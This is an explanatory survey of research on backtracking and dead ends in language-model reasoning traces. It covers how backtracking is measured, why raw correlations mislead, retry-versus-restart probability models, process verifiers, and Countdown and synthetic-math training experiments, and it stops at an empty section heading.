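# Do backtracking and failed attempts in reasoning traces improve a model's answers?

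## What counts as backtracking, and what would it mean for it to cause better answers?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before giving a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known early examples. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can be very long. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) sampled 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The traces averaged about 9,200 words.

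In a reasoning trace, a model often checks its results, abandons some approaches and tries again. Backtracking means abandoning a step or approach and resuming from an earlier point or with another approach. The abandoned part, which is not used in the final answer, is called a dead end or failed attempt.

Researchers disagree about what backtracking is good for. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a solution as a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and backtracking as a move from some state sᵢ to an earlier sⱼ. Verification (checking a step) can prompt such a move but is separate from it. They argue that backtracking should matter because the chance that every step is right falls quickly as the path gets longer. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of twenty steps is free of errors only about 36% of the time, and a model that cannot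 go back cannot correct its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) annotated more than a million traces and came to nearly the opposite view, that mid-trace changes of strategy are symptoms of unstable behaviour and not a mechanism of self-correction. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because researchers use the same term while counting different things and defending different claims.

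### How models learn to write this way

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further to imitate example texts. For reasoning models, the examples are traces, often written by a stronger model. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces about chemical reactions from a stronger model, Kimi K3. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting reaction products rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Before training, all of its traces contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After training, 13% did, close to the 11% of Kimi K3's traces.

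Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on its own traces instead of giving it examples to imitate. The model writes several traces for a question, a program checks the final answers, and the training update makes the successful traces more likely. Cai and colleagues, for example, gave 0.9 points for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format. The intermediate steps don't affect the score, so a trace with three dead ends scores the same as a direct one with the same answer and format. DeepSeek's "aha moment", a mid-trace "Wait" followed by a fresh look at the problem, comes from this kind of training. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps as well as, or instead of, the answer, so a developer who uses it has to decide how to score dead ends.

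### One short trace, taken apart

Here is an invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5.

| Passage in the trace | What it is |
|---|---|
| "Maybe count the numbers that are multiples of neither: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11... I see no short way to do this. Go back and count the multiples." | An abandoned approach. The list is the dead end, and leaving it is backtracking. |
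| "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53." | Ordinary forward work that ends in a candidate answer. |
| "Try the method on 1 to 15. It gives 5 + 3 = 8, but 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 is only 7 numbers." | A check, or verification. |
| "I counted 15 twice. There are 6 multiples of 15 up to 100, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47." | A correction. The model withdraws 53 and puts 47 in its place. |
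| "Wait, so there are 33 and 20, with 6 in both. That makes 47." | An idle "Wait". Nothing changes. |

It is easy to find phrases in real traces that sound like backtracking but change nothing. *ReflCtrl* (2025), a study of how to increase or reduce such behaviour, reprints a model's working on an arithmetic problem about selling eggs. After working out how many eggs go on breakfast and muffins, the model writes "Wait, so she uses 3 eggs in the morning" and carries on with the addition without reversing any earlier step. *ReflCtrl* calls its subject reflection, a broader term than backtracking, which covers reasoning that looks back on earlier work whether or not the model then changes anything.

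### How researchers count it

The simplest detector is a list of words. *ReflCtrl* flags any step that contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". On the invented trace, this list matches only the idle "Wait" and misses the abandoned approach, the check and the correction.

That case is contrived, but the same work includes a proper test of the keyword list. A second model, Qwen3-32B, judged 28,413 steps from 1,000 traces, marking each step where reflection began. The list flagged 15.8% of steps and the judge marked 17.3%, but they often disagreed on which ones. The judge marked only 64.8% of the steps that the list flagged, and the list flagged only 59.0% of the steps that the judge marked. The list missed reflection that began with other phrases, such as "Hold on, is that right?", and wrongly flagged steps where a keyword appeared in reflection that had already started.

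The lists also sort words differently. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) files "Wait" under reflection and "Alternatively" under backtracking, while *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) takes both as signs of backtracking. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* reports that its keywords and several model judges gave the same label to over 85% of steps. This is weaker support than it sounds, because when most steps are plain forward work, two detectors can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about which steps are reflection or backtracking. The same caution applies to *ReflCtrl*, whose list and judge agreed on 87.3% of steps.

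A model judge can, in principle, identify backtracking by meaning rather than by keywords. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used GPT-4o-mini to find text that explicitly contradicts and replaces earlier steps. Roytburg and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a rubric that excludes minor arithmetic fixes, but the rubric also lists "Wait" and "But" among the signs to look for, so their judge is not independent of the keywords. They also had two people annotate 60 traces. The people and the judge agreed fairly well on whether a trace contained any backtracking, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.712 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the kappa for the exact number of backtracks was 0.234. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a model that proposes four approaches in a row has backtracked four times, once or not at all, and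 the question has no obvious answer.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set a stricter standard. Their detector wants a verbal cue and also a real change of plan, and by that measure only 6.31% of traces contain a shift.

Another method is to track the model's candidate answers, regardless of wording. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) marked every sentence in which a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. The three models they studied, each with 32 billion parameters, proposed an answer about eight times per trace. Only 11–16% of traces contained more than one distinct answer, even though a word like "Wait" or "Hmm" followed at least half of the proposals before the last one. Most of this apparent reconsidering therefore returned to the same answer. In the invented trace, this method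 would detect the change from 53 to 47 but miss the abandoned approach, which never produced an answer.

Finally, researchers can look at a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* trained simple classifiers on these activations. They recognised backtracking and predicted it one step ahead better than surface features of the text did, though at a 5% false-alarm rate they caught at most 47% of cases. The labels came from an automated annotation pipeline, so such classifiers learn that pipeline's definition of backtracking.

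Comparing backtracking rates across studies therefore tells us very little. The "every trace" figure for Qwen3-8B on chemistry counts traces that contain at least one phrase from a list, while the 3–10% in *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT* is the share of reasoning chunks that backtrack. A trace of 300 chunks at 3% has nine backtracks, so both descriptions could fit the same trace.

Even with the same model, questions and unit, the threshold for counting a reversal as backtracking can determine the result. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had each line of their traces scored for how severe a reversal it was. Nearly every trace backtracks at the loosest threshold. At a middle threshold, 77–80% of the correct traces on the 2024 problems do, and at the strictest, backtracking events are sparse.

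### Four claims under one name

"Backtracking helps" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

(a) One claim is that training on dead ends makes a better model. An experimenter can test this by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on full traces and another on the same traces with the dead ends cut out, then comparing the two on new questions. Traces with dead ends are longer, so training sets with the same number of examples contain different amounts of text. A careful experimenter would run the comparison twice, first matching the number of examples and then the amount of text. Cai and colleagues built puzzle traces with a controlled number of dead ends, from zero to ten. They followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so their comparison also bears on the next claim.

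(b) A prior habit of backtracking makes reinforcement learning work better. To test this, the experimenter gives one copy of a model the habit, leaves another without it, puts both through identical reinforcement learning and compares how much each improves. Gandhi and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Their design is useful because its controls test two other explanations for any improvement. Some copies learned from empty traces, or from traces padded with placeholder text to the same length, to test whether extra length explained it. Another learned from traces that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers, to test whether the correct solutions explained it.

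(c) An act of backtracking raises the chance of a right answer in that trace. To test this cleanly, experimenters can stop a trace where the model might backtrack and run many continuations from exactly the same text, allowing or forcing backtracking in a random subset and blocking it in the rest. They can do this by banning words, inserting a "Wait", or steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the model's activations. Cheng and colleagues found a direction related to the model's confidence that makes a backtracking word more or less likely immediately after a proposed answer. None of these tools is perfect. Nothing in the model's reasoning prompted an inserted "Wait", and a model that cannot write "Wait" may still backtrack without a word that signals it.

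(d) A failed attempt left in the context helps what follows. A language model conditions each new word on the text so far, so a dead end keeps affecting the reasoning after the model has abandoned it. It might help by ruling something out, or it might pull later steps towards the same error. Researchers can test this by deleting the failed branch and comparing how the model continues with and without it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) made edits of this kind and introduced the failed-step fraction, which is the share of a trace's steps that lie in abandoned branches.

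Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Backtracking may help a model that has made a failed attempt, even if the model would do better without that attempt in its context. In that case, (c) is true and (d) is false. Similarly, a habit that reinforcement learning can build on could do little for a model trained only by imitation.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

Much of the evidence that people quote comes from comparing traces that backtrack with traces that do not, or correct traces with incorrect ones, rather than from any of these experiments. The results of these comparisons conflict. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states rather than written text. It counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three steps, then a different answer also led for three and became final. Instances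 with a backtrack were 34% more accurate, which the paper attributes to the revision itself. Its better evidence is that 72% of the abandoned answers were the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with 25% by chance. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted keywords in written traces and found that correct traces had fewer backtracks than incorrect ones for every model and benchmark.

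Neither correlation shows whether backtracking helps, because models both backtrack more and make more mistakes on hard questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once each, and backtracks on 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones.

| | Traces with backtracking | Traces without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 24 of 80 right (30%) | 4 of 20 right (20%) |
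| All questions | 43 of 100 right (43%) | 76 of 100 right (76%) |

Backtracking is associated with a gain of 5 points on easy questions and 10 points on hard ones. Pooling the two sets of questions produces an apparent loss of 33 points, an example of Simpson's paradox, because the traces that backtrack come mostly from hard questions.

*ReflCtrl* found that a model reflected more on grade-school mathematics problems it found harder. Its average reflection rate was 37.5% on questions it usually got wrong and 25.8% on those it nearly always got right. Within each band of difficulty, reflection had no correlation with correctness. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied mathematics traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they trained themselves. Traces with a shift of strategy were 18.35 points less accurate than those without one, and still about 8.3 points less accurate when compared with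 traces of the same problem.

Even on the same question, a trace often backtracks because it has already gone wrong, so those 8 points don't measure the harm that backtracking does. Suppose a model produces 100 traces for one question. Sixty get every step right, never backtrack and reach the right answer. The other forty make a mistake early on. Thirty of these notice the mistake and backtrack, and twelve of the thirty recover. The ten that don't backtrack all fail. Traces with backtracking are then right 40% of the time (12 of 30), and traces without it are right 86% of the time (60 of 70). This comparison makes backtracking look harmful, even though it raised the number of right answers from 60 to 72.

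The timing of backtracks can be explained in the same two ways. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that on the 2024 problems, at a fairly low threshold, 21–25% of lines in the last twentieth of wrong traces were backtracks, compared with 4–5% in correct traces. Late reversals may spoil answers, or a model that still has no good answer near the end may keep looking for one, while a model that has found one stops. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting backtracks, even with a larger sample of traces.

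An intervention can at least begin to test whether backtracking causes better answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran their models a second time on each problem with a cue to reconsider appended, and accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong. On the same models and problems, spontaneous shifts were correlated with lower accuracy. However, a prompted second pass differs from a model changing course on its own, so the experiment does not show that the spontaneous shifts were helping.

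## When should going back beat starting again?

The basic argument for backtracking uses a simple model in which a solution needs n steps and a solver gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what came before. The solver could write a whole attempt, check only the final answer, and start over whenever the answer is wrong. Or it could check every step and redo a wrong one before moving on.

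A whole attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ, so restarting takes 1/pⁿ attempts on average, or n/pⁿ steps. If the solver checks every step and never misjudges one, each step takes 1/p tries on average and the whole solution takes n/p steps. There is also a halfway case, in which the solver notices a wrong step immediately but still has to start again from the beginning. That takes (1/pⁿ − 1)/(1 − p) steps on average. At p = 0.9 the expected numbers of steps are:

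| Length of solution | Restart, checking only the final answer | Restart at the first wrong step | Redo only the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 29 | 19 | 11 |
| 50 steps | 9,700 | 1,930 | 56 |

For the fifty-step solution, noticing the error early cuts the work by a factor of about five, and keeping the earlier steps cuts it by a further factor of about 35. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) analyses the same kind of chain with p = ½. Going back takes 2n steps, while the number of steps needed for independent attempts grows exponentially with n. Parallel sampling (drawing several independent attempts at once) doesn't avoid this growth, because k attempts succeed with a probability of at most k/2ⁿ.

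If checking a step also takes as much work as c steps, redoing wrong steps takes the equivalent of n(1 + c)/p steps. For a ten-step solution at p = 0.9, that is still less work than restarting if c is below about 1.6. At p = 0.99, c has to be below about 0.1, so a solver that rarely makes mistakes on short problems may as well start again. Going back is more worthwhile on longer and harder problems, and in training experiments by Cai and colleagues, the best number of backtracks did rise with puzzle difficulty.

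### When the detector makes mistakes

Suppose the solver's error detector rejects right steps at rate f and misses wrong ones at rate m. One try then yields an accepted right step with probability p(1 − f) and an accepted wrong step with probability (1 − p)m. The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m].

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p = 0.9, and its detector rejects one right step in ten (f = 0.1) and misses half of the mistakes (m = 0.5). An accepted step is then right with probability 0.81/0.86, or about 0.94. A ten-step solution is right 55% of the time, compared with 35% without checks, and the solver writes only 11.6 steps on average instead of 10.

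In terms of odds, accepting a step multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − f)/m, which in this example raises them from 9 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The odds improve only if 1 − f is larger than m, meaning that the detector accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. If it rejects both equally often, the multiplier is 1 and there is no gain. For example, a detector that flags 30% of all steps at random leaves the ten-step solution's chance of being correct at 35% but raises the average number of steps to 14.3. A detector that rejects right steps more often than wrong ones makes the solver less accurate than it would be without checking.

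*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a random detector and a trained one on generating test cases for Python functions. The detector scored the text as a language model wrote it, and the program could erase the last four tokens (words or pieces of words) up to four times. Without backtracking, 66.0% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.3% with the random detector and 71.4% with the trained one. The random detector made almost no difference, as the model predicts. The trained detector's gain is uncertain because the result without backtracking had a standard error of 4.2 points.

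A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. At p = 0.9, a detector that accepts everything judges 90% of steps correctly but doesn't improve the solution. A detector with f = 0.1 and m = 0.5 judges only 86% correctly, yet it raises the chance that a ten-step solution is correct by 20 points. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on difficult mathematics, scores detectors by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on right steps and their accuracy on wrong ones, so a detector that accepts everything scores zero.

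In practice, developers often have to trade one kind of error for the other. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports how well models detect reasoning chains from which something is missing. A generic prompt caught 31% of the flawed chains and a prompt based on a taxonomy of errors caught 79%, both while flagging 20% of sound chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound chains. These rates are for whole chains. If a detector had the same rates on single steps, the model would give these results for a ten-step solution at p = 0.9:

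| Detector | f | m | Solution right | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 35% | 10.0 |
| Generic prompt | 0.2 | 0.69 | 40% | 12.7 |
| Taxonomy prompt | 0.2 | 0.21 | 75% | 13.5 |
| Omission prompt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 21.7 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 11.1 |

The strictest prompt gives the best accuracy short of perfection, but it requires far more computation than the taxonomy prompt for five extra points. When retries are limited, strictness can reduce accuracy. Botta and colleagues allowed only four backtracks per output, and their program scored 71.4% when it backtracked only if the detector was very confident of an error, compared with 67.6% at the ordinary cut-off.

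Allowing more retries does not make up for a detector that misses mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study a solver that keeps the first version of each step to pass a check and gives up after a fixed number of rejections. Extra retries make it less likely to give up, but they don't change the error rate among accepted steps. By their formula, guaranteeing 95% reliability requires an error rate below about 0.5% per accepted step for a ten-step solution and below about 0.05% for a hundred-step one. If 90% of attempted steps are correct and the detector wrongly rejects 10% of those, it would have to catch 96% of mistakes for ten steps and 99.6% for a hundred.

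A solver with a weaker detector can still combine the two strategies by redoing the steps it rejects and starting again if the final answer is wrong. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.5, a fifty-step solution then takes about 1,160 steps on average. That is far fewer than the 9,700 needed when the solver only starts again, but the average still grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

Lowering the error rate among accepted steps requires a better way to decide which steps to accept. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples each step repeatedly until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. In theory, assuming the samples are independent, this can complete a million steps without an error even when the model gets nearly one step in ten wrong, and the expected number of samples grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

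### When the assumptions fail

The simple model assumes that retries are independent, that errors are local, and that the solver can detect its own errors. All three assumptions are doubtful for a reasoning model.

A model that misunderstands a step may get it wrong every time. In that case, a perfect error detector would make it retry forever, and a detector that misses half of all mistakes would let a wrong version through after two tries on average. Liu and colleagues gave models 32 fresh attempts at each arithmetic problem. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 at the first attempt. If every attempt at every problem had a 14% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve 99% of the problems. The model solved 84%, so some problems were evidently much harder for it than the average suggests. A smaller model solved none of the multiplications with seven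 or more digits in 32 attempts. Unlike these fresh attempts, a retry inside a reasoning trace follows the failed attempt in the same text, which may make the same error more likely.

The step where an error appears is also not always the step that caused it. Botta and colleagues trained a small model to write 32-character strings of correctly nested brackets, and collected places where it was about to make its first mistake. When the model continued from there, it completed 33% of the strings correctly. Erasing one character first raised this to 37%, erasing four to 59%, and erasing eight to 79%. The erased brackets had broken no rule, so a legality check would not have caught them. Botta and colleagues suggest that the model errs when the text so far is unlike its training data. Their unusual openings were at least 25 characters long, though, so erasing eight characters also removed part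 of the opening. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from making the task easier.

If the error was made before the last step, redoing that step isn't enough, and the solver has to determine how far back to go. *CORE* (2026) proposes using each failure to extract a short explanation that identifies the earlier decision to change, so that the search can jump straight back to it. The method's guarantees depend on a sound verifier.

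By contrast, Azarmehr and colleagues prove that a solver that knew the expected number of steps remaining from every partial solution would never need to undo more than its latest step, because it would recognise a bad step at once. Long backtracks help only when a solver recognises bad steps late or unreliably. In their experiments, GPT-4 could only estimate its progress on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle similar to Countdown, so they let the search return to any earlier state. Their method solved 81% of the puzzles, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, an older search method, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. However, they ran it twice on each puzzle and counted a success if either run worked.

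The last assumption, that the solver detects its own errors, is the hardest to meet. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a backtracking search needs a source of next steps and a test of whether the current state is still viable. A language model supplies next steps by writing, but it has to learn the test. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that three models detected between 10% and 82% of their own errors, and that they didn't always correct the errors they detected. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and corrected 27%, while a Claude model detected 10% and corrected 29%, possibly by solving the problem again from scratch without recognising the error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked their own answers with a single call changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong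 to right.

Training can improve a model's ability to detect errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to verify solutions made it much better at catching and correcting errors mid-reasoning, while training it only to generate solutions helped marginally. A model still can't catch some errors because it lacks the necessary fact. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a model answering questions about molecular properties wrote and answered verification questions about its own claims without outside tools, and its error rate fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%.

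### Theorems about step-level checks

Botta and colleagues also prove that some very simple tasks are intractable without a process verifier, which determines whether a partial string can still be completed into a valid one. In one such task, the goal is a string of D zeros and ones with an even number of ones, but the generator always makes the total odd unless the first D − 1 digits match a secret sequence. Any algorithm then needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the generator on average. In a second theorem, they show that generation can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, even when the generator is simple and finished strings are easy to check.

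A perfect process verifier can reduce the number of calls from exponential to linear in D. To produce a string of D zeros from a generator that picks digits at random, checking only finished strings takes D × 2^D calls on average, while checking every digit takes 2D. This is the simple model with p = ½. But the theorem does not provide a way to build such a verifier. In the NP-hard example, an efficient check on partial strings would solve the problem, so the difficulty moves from the generator to the verifier.

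*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a verifier is slightly wrong. The verifier estimates the value of a partial answer, which is the average final score if the model continued from there. The goal is to produce good answers in the same proportions as the model would have written them. In one example, the verifier slightly overrates every partial answer that ends in a particular letter. A program that only moves forward favours that letter at every step, and the small biases add up until the outputs are badly skewed. In another example, the estimates are accurate but arrive one step late. They can't help the program choose its next step, but they show whether the previous step was a mistake, and the program can use that information only if it can go back.

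Their algorithm, VGB, moves randomly among partial answers by adding a step or erasing the last one. It uses the same estimate to set the chances of entering a partial answer and backing out of it, so it enters an overrated one more often but also backs out more readily. Over a long run, the errors cancel. The main theorem assumes the estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth and the check on finished answers is exact. VGB then comes as close as desired to producing answers in the right proportions, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length. This is slower than the n/p of perfect detection but much faster than exponential time. If the estimates are good only on average and there is no exact final check, the guarantee is weaker. VGB still produces most good answers with a probability not much lower than it should, so a user can draw several and pick the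 best.

The experiments support a modest version of this claim. On a synthetic task with delayed estimates, VGB found a correct answer faster than the forward-only program. When both generated Python test cases, the comparison covered only correct outputs, so it measured variety, not accuracy. VGB matched the intended spread of lengths better, but the share of distinct outputs was almost identical, at 37.4% and 37.0%. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require extra computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), which extends the approach to continuous data such as images, notes that the computation spent on checking can cancel the gains when the compute budget is small.

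Azarmehr and colleagues prove that if an adversary can distort the solver's estimates by even a small percentage, every search strategy may need exponentially many steps. This is compatible with the main theorem because the estimates measure different things. Azarmehr and colleagues' solver estimates the number of steps remaining, so a 10% error on a 1,000-step problem can hide a hundred steps in the wrong direction. The verifier in Rohatgi and colleagues' theorem estimates something closer to the chance of success. If each remaining step multiplies that chance by 0.9, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only about seven steps, however long the problem is. Azarmehr and colleagues also show that when the errors are random and independent rather than adversarial, the solver can search efficiently by averaging repeated estimates.

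## Does training on traces with dead ends beat training on clean solutions?

Comparing the two kinds of training text requires problems for which a program can write both in bulk. Countdown suits this well, and most of the experiments use it. In the puzzle below, from the training data in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), the player has to reach 16 using each of the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 once.

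| Clean solution | Search with dead ends |
|---|---|
| 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22 and 18 | 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22 and 18 |
| | 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18 and 11 |
| | 18 − 11 = 7, not 16 |
| | 18 + 11 = 29, not 16 |
| | Back to 11, 22 and 18 |
| | 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22 and 7 |
| | 22 − 7 = 15, not 16 |
| | 22 + 7 = 29, not 16 |
| | Back to 11, 22 and 18 |
| 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 18 and 2 | 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 18 and 2 |
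| 18 − 2 = 16, target reached | 18 − 2 = 16, target reached |

The program searches depth-first, meaning it follows one series of moves to its end, then returns to the last point with untried moves. Deleting the two dead ends leaves the clean solution. In the full notation used to train the models, the clean solution takes 9 lines and the search takes 35, even though this search hit only four wrong totals.

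Neither text is obviously better to learn from. The first move combines one of six pairs of numbers with one of four operations, giving 24 options. The second has 12 and the third has 4, so there are 1,152 possible paths. A model trained on clean solutions has to pick 96 − 78 as its first move without writing out any alternatives, and its training data contains no examples of recovering from a bad choice. A model trained on searches can try several options in its trace, but it also learns to write the wrong ones.

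### Learning from searches

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested this on half a million Countdown puzzles. (Kanishk Gandhi also led the 2025 study of cognitive behaviours described earlier.) They generated the traces with twelve search strategies, some depth-first and others breadth-first, which means looking at all the options at one depth before going deeper. Each strategy used a rule of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target, to skip branches that seemed unpromising. This kept the traces short enough for the model's context, but it also made the searches miss solutions, and only 57% of the searches reached the target.

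They then trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch for the same number of steps, one on the search traces, including those that failed, and the other on a correct solution to every puzzle. The search traces contained about 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 in the clean data. On new puzzles, the model trained on search traces solved 51.3%, and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%.

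Training on its own output also improved the search-trained model. In one method, Gandhi and colleagues had the model write traces for training puzzles, then fine-tuned it on the successful ones. Three rounds raised accuracy to 55.6%. A second method, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short traces, raised it to 56.5%. Successful searches also visited fewer states, about 65 on average instead of 75.

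The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the original traces had failed to solve, but only about 4% of the puzzles that none of the twelve strategies could solve. This suggests that most of the newly solved puzzles needed a different known strategy rather than a new one.

Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, asked whether correct solutions could still help a model trained on searches. The model solved 73% of training puzzles when given the first correct move and 92% when given two. But the researchers expected that fine-tuning on the resulting traces could damage the model's ability to search, because the traces were unlike the model's own output. So they took failed searches, replaced one of the moves the model had tried with the correct one, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue from there, which produced traces with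 some dead ends followed by the right move.

Fine-tuning on these traces raised accuracy by 13 points, and reinforcement learning afterwards brought the total gain to 20 points. The model then solved about 75% of new puzzles with familiar targets, compared with 65% after reinforcement learning without the spliced traces.

Moon and colleagues also varied how much of the failed search to keep before the correct move. Keeping a random amount beat keeping as little or as much as possible, with accuracy about 2 points above the next best choice. Longer histories looked more like the model's own writing but left less space for further search. So dead ends helped here largely because they kept the training text familiar to the model, and adding more was not always better. A later version of the work, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, warns that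 models trained on imperfect searches can waste computation at test time.

### A gain of 40%, taken apart

Yang and colleagues taught models to recognise a dead end without writing out a long search. Half of their training examples were clean Countdown solutions. The other half contained the start of a correct solution, then one wrong step, and ended with a marker meaning "go back". They masked the wrong step, excluding it from the training objective, so that the model would learn to recognise the error without learning to make it.

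The model never writes what comes after the marker. At test time, a separate program draws several samples, undoes the last step in some of those that contain the marker, and has the model continue from there. The program then chooses the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability.

In the 2026 conference version, Yang and colleagues report a 40% gain on Countdown over fine-tuning on clean solutions, and better results on a maze task too. Their first version includes a breakdown of the Countdown gain for two Llama 3.2 models, on new puzzles with familiar targets:

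| Training and test method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions only, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Backtracking examples added, one answer | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| The same, 8 samples, never going back | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| The same, 8 samples, going back once | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| The same, 32 samples, never going back | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| The same, 32 samples, going back once | 73.5% | 64.1% |

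With one answer per puzzle, the backtracking examples made almost no difference to the smaller model's score and lowered the larger model's by 6 points. Nearly all of the gain came from drawing several samples and choosing among them, while backtracking added 1 to 4 points.

Yang and colleagues argue that the marker helps even without any backtracking, because it lets the program discard attempts that the model flags as bad. That is plausible, since choosing by probability alone did little for the clean-trained model. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial solutions, raised the smaller model's accuracy only to 31.7%. However, they did not report how often the clean-trained model would find a right answer in 8 or 32 samples, which is an important baseline because a few lines of code can check a Countdown answer exactly. When they used a learned reward model to choose among its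 samples, accuracy was 41% with 8 samples and fell to 26% with 32, which they attributed to wrong answers that the reward model mistakenly scored highly.

The search also produced useful, clean training data. After one round of fine-tuning on the correct solutions it found, the smaller model's accuracy with a single answer rose by about 40 points, nearly to the level of the full search. The program had removed the rejected steps from those solutions, so the model benefited from the search without having to write out a search itself.

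### Errors corrected at once

Much shorter dead ends gave a clearer gain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used synthetic school mathematics problems. Each sentence of a solution calculates one quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom, from others. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on.

To create training data with errors, a program inserted, with probability r, such a false start before each correct sentence, followed by a marker for going back. After each insertion, it could add another with the same probability. This gives r/(1 − r) errors per correct sentence on average, or one for every four correct sentences at r = 0.2 and one for every correct sentence at r = 0.5.

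All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose data contained errors saw fewer problems. In the easier of the two sets, training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy rose from about 78% with clean data to about 94% with r = 0.5. Masking the errors made little difference.

At r = 0.2, the models still backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems, and their correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. They wrote so little extra text that more computation at test time can't explain the gain.

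How the errors helped is less clear. The model may have learned to avoid false starts, because each marker shows that a particular quantity can't be worked out yet, which a clean solution never states. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from "fake" errors, which they made by copying a random later step of the solution to an earlier point, even though some of those steps would have been legitimate there. But the corrections themselves could also account for much of the gain. The clean-trained model failed only about 22% of the hardest problems, so even 0.3 retries per problem could correct many of those failures.

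Letting a model trained on clean solutions try again was much less effective. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to detect false starts from the model's internal activations, and had the model regenerate any sentence the classifier flagged. The classifier was 99% accurate overall but recognised only about 60% of the model's mistakes, and the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector improved accuracy far more, as expected from the model of retries and restarts.

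The stage of training also mattered. Developers often adapt a finished model by training a small number of extra weights, a method called LoRA. When Ye and colleagues used LoRA to train a model on the error data after it had learned from clean solutions, accuracy did not improve significantly, and with the fewest extra weights it fell. Updating every weight did improve accuracy, but it took at least as much training as using the error data from the start.

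### The comparison at equal compute

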